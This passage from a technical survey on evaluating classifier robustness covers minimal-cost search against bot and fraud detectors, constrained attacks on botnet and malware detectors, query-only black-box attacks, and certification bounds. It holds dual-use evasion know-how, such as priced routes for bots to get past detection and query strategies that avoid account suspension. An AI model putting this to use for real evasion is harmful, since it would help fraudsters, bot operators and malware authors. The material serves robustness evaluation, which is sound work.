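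For a real detector, the estimate can come from the smallest successful change r(x) in continuous space, where the attacker may stop at any point, possible or not. If x* is the account at the end of the cheapest route and each step costs its own length in the norm, then

$$r(x) \le \|x - x^*\| \le \text{cost of the cheapest route from } x \text{ to } x^*.$$

The left inequality holds because x* is one of the points that continuous space allows, and the right one because a route of several steps is never shorter than the straight line. Any lower bound on r(x) will also do, so a certificate of the kind developed for images can guide a search among accounts. For a linear detector the exact distance takes one division. (An evaluator who implements the search should use the total cost so far for g. A table of search rules by Kulynych and colleagues lists only the cost of the latest step, which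 wouldn't guarantee a minimum.)

A weighted version multiplies the estimate by a number ε greater than 1, which here is a search weight and not a perturbation size. The search then favours accounts that look close to passing, usually expands fewer of them, and returns an evasion that costs at most ε times the minimum. The proof is the same as before, except that the account on the cheapest route now has a sum of

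$$g + \varepsilon h \le g + \varepsilon\,(c^* - g) \le \varepsilon\, c^*.$$

In the small example, a weight of 2 removes the ties, and the search always finishes after four expansions. In other cases, it can make the search miss the minimum. Suppose one route starts with a step that costs 1 and has a remaining cost of 3, which is estimated correctly. Another starts with a step that costs 3 and also has a remaining cost of 3, but this is estimated as 1. With a weight of 2, the cost so far plus the weighted estimate is 7 for the first route and 5 for the second, so the search follows the second and returns an evasion that costs 6, when 4 was possible.

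A single weighted search gives both a lower and an upper bound on the minimal cost of evasion, whereas an ordinary attack gives only the upper bound. For example, if a search with a weight of 5 finds an evasion that costs $10, the minimum is between $2 and $10.

### Results on a bot detector

Kulynych and colleagues motivate A* with a toy detector that has two features, each of which the attacker can raise or lower by at most 30. They bound the size of its graph at 4^30 nodes, which would take 36 years to search at one node per nanosecond. But they counted sequences of changes rather than distinct accounts. Each feature has 61 possible values, so there are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 accounts, and a search that skips accounts it has already expanded would finish in about four microseconds. The number of accounts becomes a problem when there are many features. Their real detector has eleven numerical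 features with up to 20 levels each and a list of six apps, giving up to about 10^16 accounts.

That detector is a logistic regression, a linear model, that classifies Twitter accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers with 88% accuracy. The researchers sorted each numerical feature into 20 buckets. The attacker could move one feature up or down by one bucket, or add or remove one app, and each change had the same cost. The researchers searched for the cheapest evasion for each of the 41 test accounts that the detector flagged.

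An account needed 2.2 changes on average to evade the detector, and 3.9 to evade it with 75% confidence. The minimum number of changes was up to 26 times higher than the continuous ℓ1 distance for the same account, and up to 486 times higher for the confident evasions. This is partly because moving a feature by four buckets takes four changes, while the ℓ1 distance is measured directly from the old bucket to the new one. A norm-based evaluation would therefore have made this detector look much easier to evade than it was.

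A* expanded up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search. With a weight of 5, it ran about a thousand times faster, with a guarantee that no evasion would cost more than five times the minimum. Every evasion in the basic attack still had the minimal cost, and the few in the confident attack that cost more exceeded the minimum by at most 20%.

How much the heuristic speeds up A* depends heavily on the size of its estimate relative to the cost of a single step. With ℓ1 costs, a step cost 2 and the estimate averaged 2.18. With ℓ∞ costs, a step cost 1 and the estimate averaged only 0.059. An estimate that small hardly changes the order in which the search expands accounts, so A* often had to expand almost every account at one cost level before moving to the next, and it took as long as uniform-cost search even though its heuristic was valid.

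Hill climbing did just as well in the basic attack, finding a minimal-cost evasion for all 41 accounts. In the confident attack, its worst result was also 20% above the minimum. It keeps only the best candidate at each step and never goes back, so it needs much less memory and time. But it doesn't guarantee a result near the minimum, and the researchers could tell how well it had done only because they had run the exact search. Even with no failures in 41 trials of the basic attack, the failure rate on similar accounts could plausibly be as high as 7%.

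A linear model is also close to the easiest case for hill climbing, because a given change has the same effect on the score whatever else the attacker has changed. In the earlier example of a small network built from a logical formula, no single change helped, only certain pairs, so hill climbing would have had no guidance. Hill climbing seems a reasonable choice for linear detectors, preferably checked against an exact or weighted search on a sample of inputs, but networks and large tree ensembles could behave quite differently.

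For non-linear models the main obstacle is the estimate, since a certificate for each account costs far more than one division. Kulynych and colleagues tried a shortcut on a support vector machine with a curved boundary. They treated the model as linear around each account and used the resulting distance. This can overestimate the remaining cost, so the guarantee no longer holds, though all the evasions they found turned out to be minimal. The search expanded fewer accounts than uniform-cost search but saved no time until the weight exceeded 2, because each estimate took so long to compute. (Tree ensembles have exact solvers of their own.)

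Evasions found against the linear model can also be reused against other models. Depending on the model, 38% to 74% of the cheapest evasions fooled each of four other models trained on the same data, compared with at least 84% of the high-confidence ones. This is probably because the cheapest evasions stop just across the linear model's decision boundary, while high-confidence ones look more like real people's accounts.

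Greedy search can be useful even when no estimate is available. In another experiment, Kulynych and colleagues disguised encrypted web traffic from a classifier that predicts whether someone is visiting a censored website. The search could only add dummy packets, and it was guided by the classifier's score alone. It succeeded on all 577 recordings in about 0.8 seconds each, adding 12 packets on average and 52 at most. Existing methods for disguising traffic added up to 3,000 packets. The greedy counts are only upper bounds on the true minimum, but they show that the existing methods added more packets than necessary.

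The minimum found by a graph search is only as reliable as the graph's model of which changes are possible. In the bot study, one feature lists the kinds of app an account posts from and another counts its apps. The graph allows these features to change separately, and the published evasions change the list but never the count. Some of the resulting accounts may still be possible, but someone would have to check each one.

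### Evasion priced in dollars

The same method can give its answer in money. Kulynych and colleagues restricted the attacker to changes that online services sell. A tweet or reply cost about $2, and a like or retweet $0.025. The attacker could increase these four features but not reduce them, and couldn't change anything else. Uniform-cost search gave these results:

| Goal | Accounts that can evade | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
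|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any evasion | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| Evasion with 75% confidence | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

These shares correspond to about 29 and 8 of the 41 accounts. The averages leave out accounts that couldn't evade the detector. The highest cost is lower for the harder goal because some accounts that were expensive to get past the detector could not reach 75% confidence at any price. Purchased activity rarely helped an account evade the detector if the detector was more than about 80% confident that the account was a bot.

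An average also hides how many bots can get through cheaply, which an attacker with many bots would care about most. A curve showing the share of accounts that evade detection at each price would be more useful, like a robustness curve with dollars in place of perturbation size. The evaluator can draw it from the same search results.

The researchers describe their costs as lower bounds, because they count only the cost of reaching the nearest edge of each new bucket. The graph also treats likes per tweet as a separate feature, although buying tweets lowers an account's likes per tweet. The figures are rough even at 2019 prices, but a company can act on them more easily than on an ℓ1 distance.

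### Attackers who want a profit

A fixed budget does not account for how much each evasion is worth to the attacker. Suppose an evaluator assumes that a fraudster will spend up to $10 per payment. The evaluator would then count a stolen payment of $2,000 as safe if getting it past the detector requires a new $20 card, and count a $5 payment as vulnerable if it requires $8 of changes, even though the fraudster would lose money on it.

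Kireev and colleagues therefore give each input a gain, which is what the attacker earns if it gets through. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least some amount τ. With C for the cost of the changes and G for the gain, the condition is

$$C(x, x') \le G(x) - \tau.$$

When the attacker's changes don't affect the gain, this amounts to giving each input its own budget, so any search that works with a fixed budget also works here.

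The search is greedy. At each step, it makes the change that moves the classifier's score furthest toward the wrong answer per dollar. Keeping the 10 or 100 best candidates instead of one took longer and changed the success rates by no more than a percentage point. The search works on any model that returns a score, including tree ensembles.

On average, the greedy evasions cost 1.8 times the exact minimum found by uniform-cost search, though at least half cost no more than the minimum. A few cost over 100 times the minimum. The prices in the study suggest how this can happen. On a dataset of about 600,000 online payments, the attacker could pretend to use a different device for $0.10, change email domain for $0.20 or buy another type of payment card for $20. Suppose changing the email domain alone would get a payment through, but changing the device has a larger effect per dollar, so the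 greedy search does that first. If changing the email domain doesn't help once the device has changed, the attacker ends up buying a card and spends $20.10 instead of $0.20.

An evaluator who looks only at the median would miss such cases, where the classifier looks far more robust than it is. Running the exact search on a sample would show how common they are.

On the payment data, averaged over three types of model, the greedy attack succeeded on 45% of inputs with a $10 budget, 56% when each evasion had to at least break even, and 68% without a limit. For Twitter bots, requiring each evasion to break even made a much larger difference, lowering the success rate from 87% without a limit to 22%. But the calculation treats an account's number of followers as its gain and subtracts costs in dollars from it, which in effect values each follower at a dollar. The result could be very different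 at another price per follower.

The third dataset, of home-loan applications, has a similar problem. The average profit per evasion is between $400,000 and $600,000 because the study counts the full loan amount as the attacker's gain. That is realistic only for an applicant who never intends to repay.

On the loan data, training a model against attackers with a fixed budget sometimes increased the profit of an attacker who chose targets by profit. Training against the profit-seeking attacker protected against both kinds. A defence could therefore appear to improve in a fixed-budget evaluation while its owner lost more money.

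The evaluator rarely knows the attacker's prices, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on them is enough, since a model that is robust at those prices is also robust if the changes cost more. A greedy search can still overstate robustness, because it can overlook a cheaper evasion. Even with cautious prices, a guarantee therefore requires an exact search, or a weighted one with its factor taken into account.

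Before running any attack, an evaluator can also retrain the classifier without the features that the assumed attacker can change, which leaves that attacker nothing to manipulate. This lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter data, from 75.5% to 68.5% on the payment data, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loan data. The test takes one extra round of training and shows how much accuracy a defence could preserve by keeping those features.

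### Features that depend on one another

Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on each other, but such features are common in network traffic. A botnet detector may use the total number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection, and the total must equal the product of the other two. A gradient attack that changes each feature separately will almost always break this rule.

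*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests attacks that take such rules into account. Its gradient attack, CAPGD, subtracts from the loss a penalty for how far the input is from satisfying each rule. After every step, it also recalculates any feature that the rules define in terms of others, such as the total number of bytes. Across the whole study, an earlier gradient attack with a fixed schedule of step sizes found valid evasions for only 132 inputs. CAPGD found evasions for all of those and for more than 6,500 others.

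"Constrained Adaptive Attack" compares CAPGD with MOEVA, a genetic algorithm. MOEVA keeps a population of altered inputs, varies them at random and selects those that do best on misclassification, size of change and validity. The paper's combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the inputs where CAPGD failed, much as AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence.

The study covers phishing links, loan applications, botnet traffic and hospital patients, with five neural networks for each. It allows an ℓ2 change of 0.5 and counts only evasions that satisfy all the rules. The table gives six of the 20 results, with the network in brackets. The graph search is the method of Kulynych and colleagues. The last column gives run times in seconds, in the same order as the attacks.

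| Data (network) | Accuracy before attack (%) | After CAPGD | After MOEVA | After CAA | After graph search | Run times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (TabTransformer) | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 93.2 | 1, 75, 17, 33 |
| Loans (RLN) | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 1, 50, 10, 147 |
| Loans (STG) | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 53.0 | 3, 60, 57, 191 |
| Botnet (VIME) | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 95.1 | 4, 107, 116, 924 |
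| Botnet (TabNet) | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 7, 157, 182, 816 |
| Patients (TabNet) | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 73.1 | 5, 77, 25, 10,472 |

The botnet data has 360 linear rules, compared with 14 for the phishing data and 30 for the patient data. CAPGD found no valid evasion for any of the five botnet models. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a robust accuracy of 96.1% for TabNet, when the true figure was zero. CAPGD's failure resembles gradient masking, but the network may have usable gradients that point toward impossible traffic.

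MOEVA can also stop too early. On the botnet data, the RLN network's robust accuracy was still 94.0% after 100 iterations, but it was below 40% after 200 and zero after 1,000. Two of the five botnet models still resisted the attack after 1,000 iterations. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for the robustness of neural networks on tabular data, uses CAA as its attack, so its results may also depend on how long the search runs.

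The graph search did badly in most settings, and on the patient data it once took over 400 times as long as CAA. The comparison isn't a fair test of graph search in general, because this version doesn't handle relationships between features, and an evasion that breaks one of these relationships counts as a failure. If each arrow in the graph changed dependent features together, the search would reach only valid inputs. An expert on the data would have to spend time defining those arrows, but CAPGD and MOEVA also need an expert to write down the rules.

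### From feature vectors to working programs

A malware detector computes features from a program, but usually nobody can compute a program from a chosen set of features, even if those features satisfy the rules. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). The attacker therefore has to change the program itself, check the resulting features and try again. The changes must preserve the program's malicious function, look plausible to a person inspecting the program, and survive routine cleaning such as the removal of unused code. One earlier attack added entries to an Android app's list of permissions, which a simple check for unused permissions would undo.

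Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that transplants working code into malicious Android apps. The transplanted code adds other features besides the one the attacker wants, and the attack has to account for them. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

In theory, a feature-level search can still show that a model is robust without building any programs. If the search covers every set of features that a working program could have and finds the true minimum, no real attacker can do better, so a model that survives it is robust against working programs too. This guarantee fails if the search allows only changes that are small in some norm, since one change to a program can alter hundreds of features. Most feature-level attacks also aren't exact searches, so their failure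 doesn't show that a model is robust. Their successes are uncertain too, because there may be no working program with the features they find.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a detector on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protects it against realistic attacks. Although the study concerns training rather than evaluation, its results show whether both kinds of attack exploit the same weaknesses. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, a gradient attack that preserves the required relationships between features. For Windows malware, it was AIMED, which alters program files and runs each result in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

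| Detector | Source of the extra training examples | Seconds per example | Accuracy under the realistic attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | None | – | 0 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.12 | 100 |
| Botnet | FENCE | 0.95 | 100 |
| Malware | None | – | 76.3 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 | 76.8 |
| Malware | MOEVA with rules | 36 | 75.8 |
| Malware | AIMED | 45.3 | 95.2 |

The botnet rows are for one of three datasets, and the other two also reached 100% with either attack. Training on the PGD examples worked perfectly even though none of them satisfied the rules for real traffic. Both attacks changed the features in nearly the same direction and relied mostly on the number of bytes sent from one port. On malware, the attacks that needed less compute changed the features in quite different directions from AIMED, and by far smaller amounts. Generating four times as many examples with these attacks didn't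 help.

The botnet result is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment compared two attacks that both work on features. FENCE's designers say that its output can be converted back into traffic, but no traffic was sent in the study. The malware experiment did use working programs, and there the easily generated examples failed. A third experiment, on text, gave an intermediate result. Training a detector of offensive tweets on misspelled words raised its accuracy under a synonym attack from 12% to 19%, while training it on the synonym attack itself raised it to 43%.

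The malware experiment can't separate the effect of realism from that of size, because the examples from the faster attacks differed from the working ones in both. PGD also had to use a neural network as a stand-in for the detector, a random forest, which has no gradients. But MOEVA needs no gradients, and its examples still gave no protection, though all of them obeyed the stated rules. MOEVA also took 80% as long per example as AIMED, the working attack, so choosing it would save an evaluator little time.

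These results suggest checking a feature-level attack on a few dozen working examples before relying on it. If both attacks change the same features in the same direction and by similar amounts, the feature-level attack may be a reasonable substitute when testing that detector. If they don't, the robust accuracy it gives could be badly wrong.

Computing time is less of an obstacle for evaluation than for training. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that AIMED takes 45 seconds per file in their timing results, but one to two minutes in their description of the set-up. Attacking 200 files would therefore take 2.5 to 7 hours on one machine. With that many files, an accuracy near 76% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Building such an attack for a detector that doesn't have one takes much longer, because someone has to find changes that keep the program working and set up a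 safe place to run it.

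## Evaluating a classifier through queries alone

A company that buys a malware detector, or sends its payment data to a fraud-scoring service, usually can't see the model's parameters or compute its gradients, so it can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Some services return a score, such as a probability of fraud, while others return only a decision.

Scores give the evaluator much more information than decisions do. The linear detector from earlier gives its flagged input (3, 1) a score of 10. After lowering x2 by 1, an evaluator who can see scores gets 6, and so knows that the change helped and by how much. An evaluator who can see only decisions gets "flagged" both times.

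### Near-cheapest evasion with few queries

Decisions alone can still be enough to evaluate a simple classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked when an attacker can get close to the minimal adversarial cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Their attacker starts with one flagged and one accepted input, knows which features the classifier uses, and may submit any combination of feature values.

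For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can find a successful change whose cost is within any chosen factor of the minimum, as long as the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The attacker first turns the flagged input into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the classifier's answer flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and a binary search on its value leads to the decision boundary. There the attacker can measure the other features' weights relative to that one. In the example, raising x1 by 1 adds 3 to the score, and lowering x2 by 0.75 cancels this, so x2 has 4/3 the weight of x1. Changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, here x2, is then optimal. The same weights apply to every input, so an evaluator has to estimate them only once.

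This kind of measurement doesn't work on yes-or-no features, because they can't change by a fraction such as 0.75. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the answer is NP-complete. Suppose three features have weights 3, 5 and 7, a fourth has weight 0.5, and the classifier flags totals above 10. The fourth feature can change the answer only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 10, as 3 and 7 do. With hundreds of features, such a sum can be very hard to find.

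They nevertheless give an efficient method that finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes count equally. It starts from an accepted email and treats each difference from the spammer's preferred message as a change. It undoes any change it can without getting the email flagged, and replaces two changes with one wherever that works. If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would outweigh the two least useful current ones combined, so the method could still replace those two with one.

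On two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the method did better than its guarantee. The median cost was 10% to 17% above the minimum, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use, and the highest was 50% above. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. These figures leave out 16% of the runs on one filter and 28% on the other, because the search found no single word that changed the filter's answer.

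### From one line to many

Many decision-only methods rely on a binary search along a line. Suppose the evaluator knows that the example input is still flagged after lowering x2 by 1 and passes after lowering it by 16. Each query tests the geometric mean of the two current bounds, because this choice shrinks the ratio between them fastest in the worst case.

| Query | Reduction in x2 | Answer | Boundary lies between |
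|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | passes | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | flagged | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 2.83 | passes | 2 and 2.83 |
| 4 | 2.38 | flagged | 2.38 and 2.83 |
| 5 | 2.59 | passes | 2.38 and 2.59 |

The true distance is 2.5, and after five queries the upper bound is 9% above the lower one. If the bounds start a factor G apart, bringing them within a factor k takes

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log G}{\log k} \right\rceil$$

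queries. With G = 16, five queries are enough for k = 1.1, and three more bring the bounds within about 1% of each other.

This gives the distance in one direction only. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, found a way to combine many such lines when either the flagged or the accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. (For a linear classifier, both regions are convex.)

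When changes are measured in ℓ1, those of total size C or less form a diamond around the input. Each corner changes a single feature, so D features give 2D corners. If the flagged region is convex and the detector flags every corner, it also flags everything inside the diamond, so C is a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that evades detection. If any corner passes, C is an upper bound. The evaluator can therefore run a single binary search on C, with at most 2D queries per step, or 2DL over L steps. For 1,000 features and five steps, that is at most 10,000 queries.

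Nelson and colleagues also give a variant that searches one direction for several steps before checking the rest. In the worst case, the number of queries it needs grows with √L times D instead of L times D, but because of the constants, its proven bound is lower only at about eight steps or more. No method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries.

Under ℓ2 the corners prove much less. The set of allowed changes is now a ball, and the largest ball that fits inside a diamond of size C has radius C/√D. With 100 features, 200 flagged corners at distance C show only that the minimum is at least C/10. To do better, the evaluator has to query other directions, and the number needed grows exponentially with D. Getting within a factor k of the ℓ2 minimum takes at least

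$$\left(\frac{k^2}{k^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries in the worst case. For 100 features that is about 1.3 million for a factor of 2, and about 10^37 for a factor of 1.1. An evaluator who knows that the detector is linear can avoid this by estimating the weights first.

A convex accepted region needs a different method. An anomaly detector might accept only traffic within some distance of a typical example, and this region can touch the middle of the diamond's face while all the corners are flagged. Nelson and colleagues instead take a random walk inside the accepted region and repeatedly cut away the part farthest from the original input. This works with high probability under both ℓ1 and ℓ2. The number of queries is polynomial, but it grows roughly as D^5, so the method is impractical even for 100 features, which would take around 10^10 queries.

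Neural networks and tree ensembles generally have no convex region on either side of the decision boundary, so these guarantees don't apply to them. The methods evaluators use on such models don't guarantee how close their results are to the minimum.

### Searching with scores

Estimating one gradient from scores by changing one feature at a time takes about 150,000 queries for a standard ImageNet picture, which has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, instead adds random vertical stripes to the image and then tries squares, using one query for each square. Squares work well because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are particularly sensitive to them.

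*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) tests two other approaches. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate a gradient from the scores of random points around the current image. Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) moves a group of candidates toward their weighted average, in which candidates with better scores count more. Both methods searched over low-resolution changes to ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. The table compares their results on three undefended networks with published figures for Square Attack.

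| Method | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,388 | 1,044 | 729 |
| CBO | 417 | 250 | 140 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

These query counts are averages over the pictures on which each attack succeeded, and no attack failed on more than 1.6% of pictures. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures. When attacks had to produce a specific wrong class, the median for NES on Inception v3 rose to 7,651 queries, and CBO lost its advantage on that network.

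Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can mislead when methods fail at different rates. Roith and colleagues also tested attacks that change only one pixel of each picture. On Inception v3, a simple random search succeeded on 4.3% of pictures with an average of 32 queries, while CBO succeeded on 7.5% with an average of 1,131. Random search's average is 35 times lower only because it leaves out the harder pictures, on which random search failed. Averaged over all pictures, including failures, random search used slightly more queries than CBO.

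Attacking robust networks takes far more queries. For a well-known adversarially trained network on MNIST digits, the Square Attack paper used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, and Roith and colleagues gave CBO the same total of 1,000,000 queries per image. Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 88.25% and CBO to 88.53%, both below the 89.62% left by white-box PGD. The best white-box attack listed reached 88.0%, so PGD had missed some adversarial examples.

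The attack uses its whole query budget on each image that survives. At a robust accuracy of 88.5%, testing 1,000 images this way takes about 885 million queries, which would cost $885,000 on a remote service that charges a tenth of a cent per query.

One way to save queries is to do more computation between them. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far and infers the gradient from it. It then chooses the direction in which the loss should fall most, if it falls at all. In the paper's example, two directions each have a 98% chance of lowering the loss, but the expected decrease is ten times larger in one than in the other. The paper reports an average speed-up of 5.4 times over competing methods in black-box attacks. That would be useful to someone who pays for each query, but it doesn't show how close the search comes to the smallest change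 that fools the classifier.

### Searching with decisions

The HopSkipJump attack needs only the classifier's decisions. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, break this attack and several others into common steps. HopSkipJump starts from any misclassified input, however different from the original, and uses binary search between the two to find a point on the decision boundary. It then applies many small random changes to that point and submits each result to the classifier. It averages these changes, reversing the sign of those that don't cause an error, to estimate the direction that leads most directly across the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, searches back toward the original input for a closer boundary point, and repeats.

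Four queries around a boundary point of the linear detector show that raising either feature slightly gets the input flagged and lowering either slightly gets it through. The estimated best direction is therefore to lower both features equally. The true best direction is (−3, −4), so the estimate is only 8 degrees off. An image has thousands of features, so a good estimate takes many more queries.

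HopSkipJump starts with a valid adversarial example and uses further queries only to bring it closer to the original input, so stopping early makes the reported distance too large.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how many queries decision-based attacks need against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The target was a median distance of 10 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞. They treated each picture's original class as the one a detector would flag:

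| Norm | Attack | Median queries | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 |

RayS, which flips the direction of change for whole blocks of pixels, needs far fewer queries than HopSkipJump under ℓ∞. Square Attack averaged 73 queries on the same type of network, but with a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), so access to the classifier's scores explains only part of the difference.

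### When flagged queries cost more

A social network that catches someone uploading banned pictures may suspend the account, whereas harmless uploads cost almost nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore price an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where c₀ is the basic price of any query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one. This is the attacker's cost. An evaluator who pays a flat fee to test a detector pays the same for every query. But the evaluator should record both counts, so that anyone can later work out what the attack would cost under other prices.

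In the table above, the ranking is the same by either count. It changes once attacks use a different search. In a binary search, about half the queries are flagged. The alternative is to start from the accepted end and approach the original input in small steps, stopping at the first flagged query. Suppose a line has 10,000 possible boundary positions, all equally likely. These are the average costs in units of one unflagged query:

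| Search | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries | Cost if a flagged query costs 1 | Cost if it costs 1,000 | Cost if it costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13 | 6,700 | 6.7 million |
| Steps of 100, then of 1 | 2 | 99 | 101 | 2,100 | 2.0 million |
| Steps of 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1.0 million |

Each search is the cheapest of the three at one of these prices.

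OPT benefits most from switching to stepwise searches. It spends 98% of its queries measuring distances along lines, and a stepwise search can do this with one flagged query per line. HopSkipJump spends 93% of its ℓ2 queries on single points near the boundary, where roughly half are flagged regardless of the search method. With stepwise searches, OPT makes fewer flagged queries than ordinary HopSkipJump, although it makes many more queries in total.

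The stealthiest ℓ2 attack in the study, a modified HopSkipJump, reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that their stealthy ℓ2 attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. The stealthy version of RayS did much better, reducing flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 while making only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones.

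Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that unflagged queries can also use up an attacker's accounts. Their example is X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, they say, suspends an account after five to ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged and a million unflagged queries would use up 10 accounts for the flagged queries and about 400 for the unflagged ones. On those figures, a flagged query uses up only 240 times as much of an account as an unflagged one, which is too little to justify the stealthy HopSkipJump. The calculation assumes that the attacker opens a new account whenever the daily limit runs out. An attacker who can wait until the next day has less reason to worry about unflagged queries.

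Salmani and colleagues adapt the search to any cost ratio. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an accepted one, they test the point that lies 1/(c + 1) of the way from the accepted end. With c = 3, that is a quarter of the way, so the query has a one-in-four chance of being flagged. At c = 1,000, they find that binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as their rule. On the line with 10,000 positions, their rule would cost about 2,600 at that ratio, compared with 2,100 for the steps of 100, so it doesn't quite minimise the expected cost, although they describe it as doing so.

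HopSkipJump's direction estimate needs fewer flagged queries if the attack samples around a point slightly inside the accepted region and gives more weight to the flagged answers, which are rarer there. Reported improvements are up to 40% across various query prices and attacks.

### Failed searches and substitute models

A failed query-only search shows only that one method found no adversarial example within one query budget. For example, the black-box attack that won a public challenge on an MNIST network in 2017 left it with a robust accuracy of 92.76%. Square Attack later reduced the same network's robust accuracy by a further 4.5 percentage points.

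Multi-line search is an exception, because flagged corners prove a lower bound if the flagged region is convex. Queries can disprove convexity by finding an accepted point halfway between two flagged ones, but they can't prove it, however many midpoints are flagged.

An evaluator can estimate how often a query-only search misses by trying it on a similar model with known parameters. White-box attacks first identify vulnerable inputs for that model, and the search is then run on those inputs with the same query budget it had on the purchased detector. If it misses 30 out of 100, its failures on the detector are weak evidence of robustness. With a remote service, it also makes sense to resubmit a few earlier inputs from time to time to check whether the model has changed, because a binary search may combine answers from two different classifiers if the provider updates the model during the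 test.

Transfer attacks need far fewer queries. The evaluator uses gradients to attack a substitute model, then submits the results to the real detector, with one query per candidate. A success is as conclusive as one found by direct search, but a failure shows less because the substitute may be too unlike the detector.

Aiming for a confident error on the substitute helps, since high-confidence evasions transferred better than minimal ones in the Twitter bot study. If the changes can vary continuously, a binary search back toward the original input can then reduce them with a few more queries. HopSkipJump can also start from the transferred example.

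A transfer attack doesn't depend on useful scores from the detector, so it can succeed where Square Attack fails because the scores are rounded or random. Running it first also leaves more of the query budget for the inputs that survive it. With ten candidates for each of 1,000 inputs, it takes at most 10,000 queries, half the query budget of one Square Attack restart on a single image in the MNIST test.

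## Proving robustness with solvers and bounds

An evaluator who has the model's parameters can search for adversarial examples and can also try to prove that none exist for a given input. A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a set of allowed changes, and tries to produce such a proof, called a certificate. For a neural network, it computes the smallest lead that the true class's score can have over each other class's score under those changes. If every lead provably stays above zero, the input is certified.

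A sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable input, and a complete one decides every input given enough time. All the methods in this section are sound if the arithmetic is exact, but the fast ones are incomplete, so they leave some robust inputs undecided. Running a verifier at several perturbation sizes gives the largest size it can certify for each input. Plotting these sizes over a test set gives a curve that lies on or below the true robustness curve.

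### Interval bounds

The cheapest method replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u. The lowest possible output combines positive weights with the lower ends and negative weights with the upper ends, and the highest output does the reverse. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, write this as

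$$l_{\text{out}} = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b, \qquad u_{\text{out}} = W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b,$$

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range that enters the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes.

A function with two ReLU units shows what goes wrong:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

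Here y is the distance between x1 and x2, so it can't exceed 2. Interval bounds put each difference between −2 and 2, each ReLU between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 4. But y could reach 4 only if x1 − x2 were 2 and −2 at the same time. The bound is too loose because it is computed separately for each ReLU, without using the relation between them. In a deep network, such errors grow from layer to layer.

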